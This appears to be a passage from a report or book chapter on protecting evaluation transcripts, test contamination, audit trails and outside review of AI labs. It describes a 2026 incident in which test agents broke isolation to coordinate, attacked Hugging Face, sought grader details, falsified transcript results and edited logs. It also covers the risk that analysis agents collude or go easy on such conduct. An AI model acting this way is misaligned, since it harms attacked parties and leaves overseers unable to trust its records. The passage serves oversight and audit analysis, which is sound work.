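Project Lily led to a leak. Cox saw real prompts and internal documents, so users' words reached a journalist despite the confidentiality rules OpenAI imposes on its service providers. The disclosure served the public because users learned who was reading their conversations, but someone with worse motives could have used the same access to blackmail a user.

The Insider reports that the contractors work through Mercor, a company that supplies workers to AI developers, and that Mercor uses a recruiting firm called Crossing Hurdles. Each additional company has its own staff, accounts and security practices. OpenAI can require all of them to keep conversations confidential, but it can't supervise hundreds of people as closely as a small team in its own office.

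Data can leak without anyone intending harm. In June 2025, journalists found that Scale AI, an annotation company, had kept client project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The company then disabled public sharing. Encryption wouldn't have helped, because the service decrypts a document for anyone with permission to open it, which here included everyone with the link. A team can avoid this by requiring people to sign in with a named account to open any document, including rubrics and training guides, which often quote real items as examples.

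Contractors may also see personal data with the company's permission. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what its contractors see but allows them to access certain personal information in projects on personalising its AI. Users who learn of this access from the news may feel much as they would about a leak.

A team could have only its own employees review the most sensitive conversations and send contractors only items that a person has checked after redaction. This costs more and reduces the number of reviewers, so it makes sense mainly for flagged conversations about violence, health or abuse. Contractors could still review transcripts of standard tests, which don't involve members of the public.

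### Keeping tests out of training data

If a model trains on the questions of a test, its score no longer measures how well it can solve new problems. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 tasks without having seen the answers, and the answers to 20 of the tasks then enter its training data. If it then solves all 20 of those and 40% of the other 80, its score rises from 40 to 52.

The team can compare this score with one on 100 new tasks of similar difficulty, but the result may be inconclusive. Even if nothing had leaked, chance would produce a gap of at least 12 points about one time in eleven. If the team knows which 20 tasks leaked, it should compare those with the rest, because a gap between 100% on the leaked tasks and 40% on the others is far harder to explain by chance.

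Training a model on review data can spoil a test more thoroughly than training it on the questions alone. A transcript may include the intended solution, several attempts at it and the grader's rules, and the findings show what reviewers regard as suspicious. A model trained on findings about deception might become more honest, or might learn to avoid the signs that reviewers look for. Its score would improve either way, so the team would need a new test to tell which had happened.

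A canary string is a long random string included in every file of a test. Developers who want to keep the test out of their training data can search for the string and discard any document that contains it. They can also use the string to check for mistakes, since a model that can complete it from the first half has almost certainly seen it in training.

Canary strings work only if developers search for them and the strings stay with the text. If a reviewer copies five messages into a report, the excerpt contains a test question but no canary. Translations, screenshots and summaries lose it too, so review software should add the string automatically to every excerpt and export. Checking whether a model can repeat the string is unreliable, because the model may have learned the questions without the string or seen the string in an article about canaries.

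If evaluation transcripts are stored in an account that training software has no permission to read, a company's engineers can't accidentally include them in training data along with other logs. This protection matters most where the same contractors and tools are used for both evaluation and training, because work like Project Lily produces data specifically to improve a model.

Access control doesn't cover copies that leave the data store. An outside evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers to run the test, and may send the transcripts to another company's model for scanning. OpenAI says it doesn't train on data from its developer platform or business accounts by default, but personal ChatGPT accounts allow training by default. A reviewer who pastes a confusing transcript into her personal account for help could therefore make it eligible for training. According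 to Tom's Hardware, opting out of training later doesn't affect chats already collected. The team should give reviewers an approved assistant so that they aren't tempted to use their own.

Someone who reviews a test and later writes training exercises may also reproduce its ideas from memory without copying a word, and neither a canary string nor a storage rule would detect this. The best protection is to replace tasks regularly and keep some that few people have seen.

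### Deleting the text and keeping the decision

Teams need to delete conversations to protect privacy, but they must keep every entry in the audit trail. They can do both by storing the conversation text separately from the trail. The trail can record the content hash, the versions, the findings and the people involved. Deleting the text leaves the chain of hashes intact because each link depends on the recorded content hash, not on the text.

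Deleting an item includes deleting its backups, and finding every copy is difficult. If each item has its own encryption key, the team can destroy that key instead, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 items take about 3 megabytes, so they are easy to manage separately. The method fails if somebody has backed up the key or exported an unencrypted copy.

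The remaining hash of a short message, such as "I did it", is open to guessing. As with the records in a Merkle tree, the software can prevent this by adding a long random number *s* to the text *t* before hashing:

*h* = H(*s* ‖ *t*)

If the team destroys *s* along with the text, nobody can test guesses any more, but a user who has kept a copy of the conversation also can't prove that it is the one the reviewer read. For most personal conversations, privacy seems more important than being able to prove this.

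Reviewers' comments can preserve information the team meant to delete, as in "user says his brother John has a gun". Reviewers can instead cite the message number and the rubric clause. The software can also encrypt free-text comments with the item's key, but then deleting the conversation also deletes the explanation.

Suppose the team destroys the key to a conversation two years after closing the case:

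| Question | After deletion |
|---|---|
| Who judged the item, when, and under which rubric? | The team can still answer |
| Has anyone altered the recorded finding? | The team can still check |
| How often did reviewers agree? | The team can still calculate this from the original votes |
| Was the finding right? | Nobody can recheck it |
| Would a new rubric or a lower referral threshold change the result? | Nobody can tell |
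| Did redaction hide something important? | Nobody can tell |

If users have six months to appeal, the team should keep the text for at least that long, and until any open appeal is resolved. Before a large batch expires, someone should reread a random sample, since this is the last chance to estimate how many findings were wrong. The team should also log each deletion in the audit trail, with the date, the rule that required it and the people who approved it.

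Transcripts of ordinary test runs usually contain no personal data, so the team can keep them for as long as it keeps the findings. For a user's conversation, it could keep a short redacted excerpt that supports the finding and delete the rest. Anyone who rechecks the finding would then have to trust that the deleted messages didn't change the excerpt's meaning.

De-identified copies need a deletion date too. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule exempts chats that the company has de-identified and separated from the user's account. If the filter missed a name, it stays in the copy, and the company may no longer know whose chat it was or be able to find it when the user asks for deletion.

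## Access for outside reviewers

A laboratory that secures its transcripts also controls who can check its findings. Outside reviewers need enough evidence to be able to disagree with the laboratory, and permission to publish what they find. The best-documented attempt at such a review so far followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and many were stuck on tasks that had accidentally been made impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

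Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate how agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and the conditions under which the three investigators studied it.

### The terms at OpenAI

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test contributed. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

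The investigators expected two days on site and got six, over three visits. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its models, or roughly $300 per transcript. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for data. They also couldn't run the main model involved, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

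OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that wasn't already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' recorded reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they were unsure what an agent had meant. Paraphrasing matters most for judgements about intent, because it can make a hesitant agent sound determined, or the reverse.

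The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators describe the gap, the investigators would have had to change this statement. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important, but they don't have to guess whether a key finding was removed. Any outside reviewer can ask for the same arrangement, which places little burden on the developer.

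*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that the work should not be called an audit. By 2025, when METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it could read both redacted and unredacted drafts and comment publicly on what the company had removed.

### Checking that the transcripts were complete

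OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. Its staff had found them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Transcripts chosen this way cover the attack well but can leave out what led up to it.

The investigators could check the transcripts against a copy of the main message board the agents had used. During the August visits, they picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Most of the activity was missing from the set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated that roughly 30% was present.

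OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. It returned 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set and brought the total to about 1,300. An outsider can evaluate a rule like this much more easily than a selection made by staff, because the rule doesn't depend on anyone's idea of which transcripts are interesting.

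The investigators repeated their test on the larger set, using 100 random messages and excluding files. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them. They linked another six to an agent in the set without finding the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. They could not identify the author of the remaining message. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it.

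| | Messages out of 100 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Author found in the set | 99 | 94.6% to almost 100% |
| Exact action found | 93 | 86% to 97% |

The sample alone therefore doesn't quite support "well over 95%", although a separate estimate of how much activity was missing from the transcripts gave a similar result. OpenAI also chose the transcripts because they mentioned the main message board, and the investigators tested them with messages from the same board. Both the selection and the test would have missed an agent that communicated only by some other route. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system. The investigators thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but didn't check it carefully.

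The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was nine hours. A reviewer can avoid much of this work by asking at the start for time stamps, the rule used to select the transcripts, and a second source to check them against.

The larger set changed both the findings and the confidence in them. The investigators learned only on their last visit that some of the transcripts contained false records.

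### Transcripts with false records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained some results that agents had deliberately falsified. In these places, the result shown for an agent's action isn't what the action produced. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They found no agent that had falsified a large part of its record or used a false result to achieve something further.

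The agents wanted to deceive a grader, not a person. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but believed an automatic grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the investigators think their scan missed others.

The 7% figure is probably too low as well. An earlier scan for deception missed the falsified results, and the scan that found the 96 transcripts overlooked some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect. The investigators argue that the crude tests they found are far from a falsification that leaves no trace, and that if any agent had managed one, they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate skill. That is reasonable, but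 it depends on the scans being good enough to notice those attempts.

Agents also tried to edit their past records. They changed some log files they could access, but this didn't affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from elsewhere. The investigators saw no successful edits to the transcripts, though they couldn't rule them out.

Storing records where the agent couldn't reach them stopped it from altering them later, but didn't keep false results from being recorded in the first place. Even a tamper-evident log would only have preserved those false results, so a reviewer has to compare the logged results with a separate record, such as one from the machine that was supposed to carry out the action.

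### Reading by AI

Most of the transcripts were long, and many ran to several million tokens. At the reading speed used earlier, one million tokens takes about 50 hours to read. If all three investigators had read for 14 hours a day for six days, they would have read about five million tokens, or perhaps one or two transcripts. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens, one person would need more than 30 working years to read all 1,300.

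The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of other agents. These analysis agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, rated what they found from 1 to 5 and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many of the messages and some passages from the transcripts, usually ones an analysis agent had picked out. Greenblatt jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which reprints a New York Times article.

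Some errors went unnoticed for a long time. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect they missed other errors. They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent check the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. Anyone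 who relied on either account would have judged the action too leniently.

As in the simulated stroke trials, errors in the same direction do more damage than random ones. If a scanner misses 20% of deceptive acts at random, the total will be too low, but the remaining cases will still be a representative sample. If it instead misses the acts that the agent justified most persuasively, the remaining cases will make agents seem worse at deception than they are.

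The investigators had no protection against deliberate deception by the analysis agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents, and reading the transcripts could have alerted it to the possibility of colluding with other agents. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident they would have caught any.

Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. This convincingly explains why they didn't read everything by hand, but it doesn't show that they had to rely on a model involved in the incident. A model from another developer would be less likely to share that model's biases, although OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its transcripts to a rival. OpenAI could instead run a model with freely downloadable weights on its own machines, but that model would be worse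 at analysing the transcripts.

Reviewers can also test their analysis agents with seeded items, including some cases of deception with a plausible excuse. The investigators got one such test by accident, from the falsification that the scan missed.

### Objections and the investigators' defence

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told the New York Times that the investigation had covered a small part of the events and arguably not the most important. OpenAI had set the investigation's dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. Shlegeris considers that intrusion more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing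 the problem.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such tight limits. She pointed out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, though those industries care about their intellectual property too. The comparison is fair on secrecy, but those industries have regulators with legal powers, whereas METR and Redwood could only ask for access.

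The investigators' dependence on OpenAI's consent may also have influenced the text. They write in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies. They knew a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They also accepted some of OpenAI's feedback on emphasis and tone, but they stand by their factual claims and conclusions.

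They deserve credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which passages it softened. A review team could reduce the problem by giving a neutral party the draft it wrote before the developer commented, along with a log of every later change. The developer's secrets would stay private, and a court or regulator could still find out how the text had changed.

The history of the drafts supports the investigators. In the first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was, and OpenAI invited them back. In the second, they warned that most of the relevant activity was probably missing, and OpenAI supplied the larger set. Cotra said that their view of the incident changed in big ways over the six days. The right to publish the limits of their access seems to have mattered more than any other term, because each published gap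 would have reflected badly on OpenAI.

The investigation also corrected the public account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the visits, relays OpenAI's explanation that the agents broke in to steal answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were mainly looking for information about how the grader worked. (Analysis agents did the classification behind this, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail.)

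OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the experience to better support later investigations. The evidence suggests that the inquiry into one week of agent behaviour was valuable, but that its terms would be too narrow for an audit of the company.

### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind on 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Six of the seven agreed questions closely match parts of the proposal. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators would also find out whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

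| | METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly from one week |
| Staff | Interviews | Interviews with nine researchers |
| Training data | Search it for similar incidents; ideally, remove parts of it and test the effect | Outside the agreed scope |
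| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Access to the model matters because a transcript shows only what happened. Suppose investigators suspect that agents attacked Hugging Face because their tasks were impossible. With the model, they could run it 100 times on impossible tasks and 100 times on possible ones and compare the results. With transcripts alone, they can see that many of the attackers had impossible tasks, but not whether agents given possible tasks would have behaved differently. The proposal allows for a narrower investigation first, to give the public basic facts quickly, and the August work fits this first stage.

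Proposals like this deal with a single incident. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a more general standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A shared minimum helps evaluators because, without one, a developer can choose whichever evaluator asks for the least. The standard is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether evaluators are willing to turn down work that doesn't meet it.

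Developers have a legitimate worry about giving outsiders more access, since evaluators can be hacked too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The incidents support OpenAI's decision to let the investigators read its logs only on site, but not the six-day limit, because a longer visit need not move more data out of the building.

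### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These evaluators could watch training as it happens and talk to staff, whereas an investigator who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct events.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, and although it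 may still do careful work, it has more to lose from a damaging finding than an evaluator with no other ties to Anthropic. Anthropic says standards for funding, access and reporting remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, gives more of the terms.

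| Assessor | What it will examine | A main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
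| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's publication terms improve on the August terms in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

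The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If it had no access to those records and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets the company block publication of an inconvenient fact if it controls the only records.

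None of this amounts to employee-level access. According to thezvi, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It contrasts the agreements with a proposal METR made in October, under which outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as is the New York Times, but the restrictions it lists come from the companies' own announcements.)

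Three safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and whom OpenAI has since fired, also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access. The official reason for firing the three was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not that was justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. Interviews are of little use if employees are afraid to answer, so an agreement on access should state what staff may discuss without asking permission.

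Thezvi still welcomes the agreements as a first step, with good reason. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and examine samples of the model's training attempts, which it couldn't do in August. The new arrangements also last much longer than six days. An assessor that works inside several rival laboratories, as METR may come to do, will need the conflict-of-interest walls described earlier.

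### Which external audits the law requires

Companies can change their pledges when their circumstances change. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major laboratories signed the White House accord, which commits their companies to using independent external auditors. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting that commitment. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face criticism but no legal penalty.

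Of the three approaches, only the state measures, Illinois SB 315 and California's 2026 auditor law, can create a legal duty, and only for the companies they cover and once they are in force. California's earlier Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

Requiring a company to hire an auditor wouldn't by itself solve the problems that arose at OpenAI. If the law lets the company choose the evidence, an auditor could receive the equivalent of the first 285 transcripts and never learn that most of the activity was missing. An audit law is much more useful to a reviewer if it gives the auditor a right to the underlying records, stops the company from dismissing an auditor over an unfavourable finding, and requires a public statement of anything the auditor asked for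 and didn't get.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 concerns access to the model, so the Commission would have to use its separate power to request documents and information if it wanted records of a past incident.

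Courts can also compel a company to produce evidence. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegations are untested, but if the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could demand internal records under court supervision, including those from the weeks that OpenAI kept out of the August investigation.
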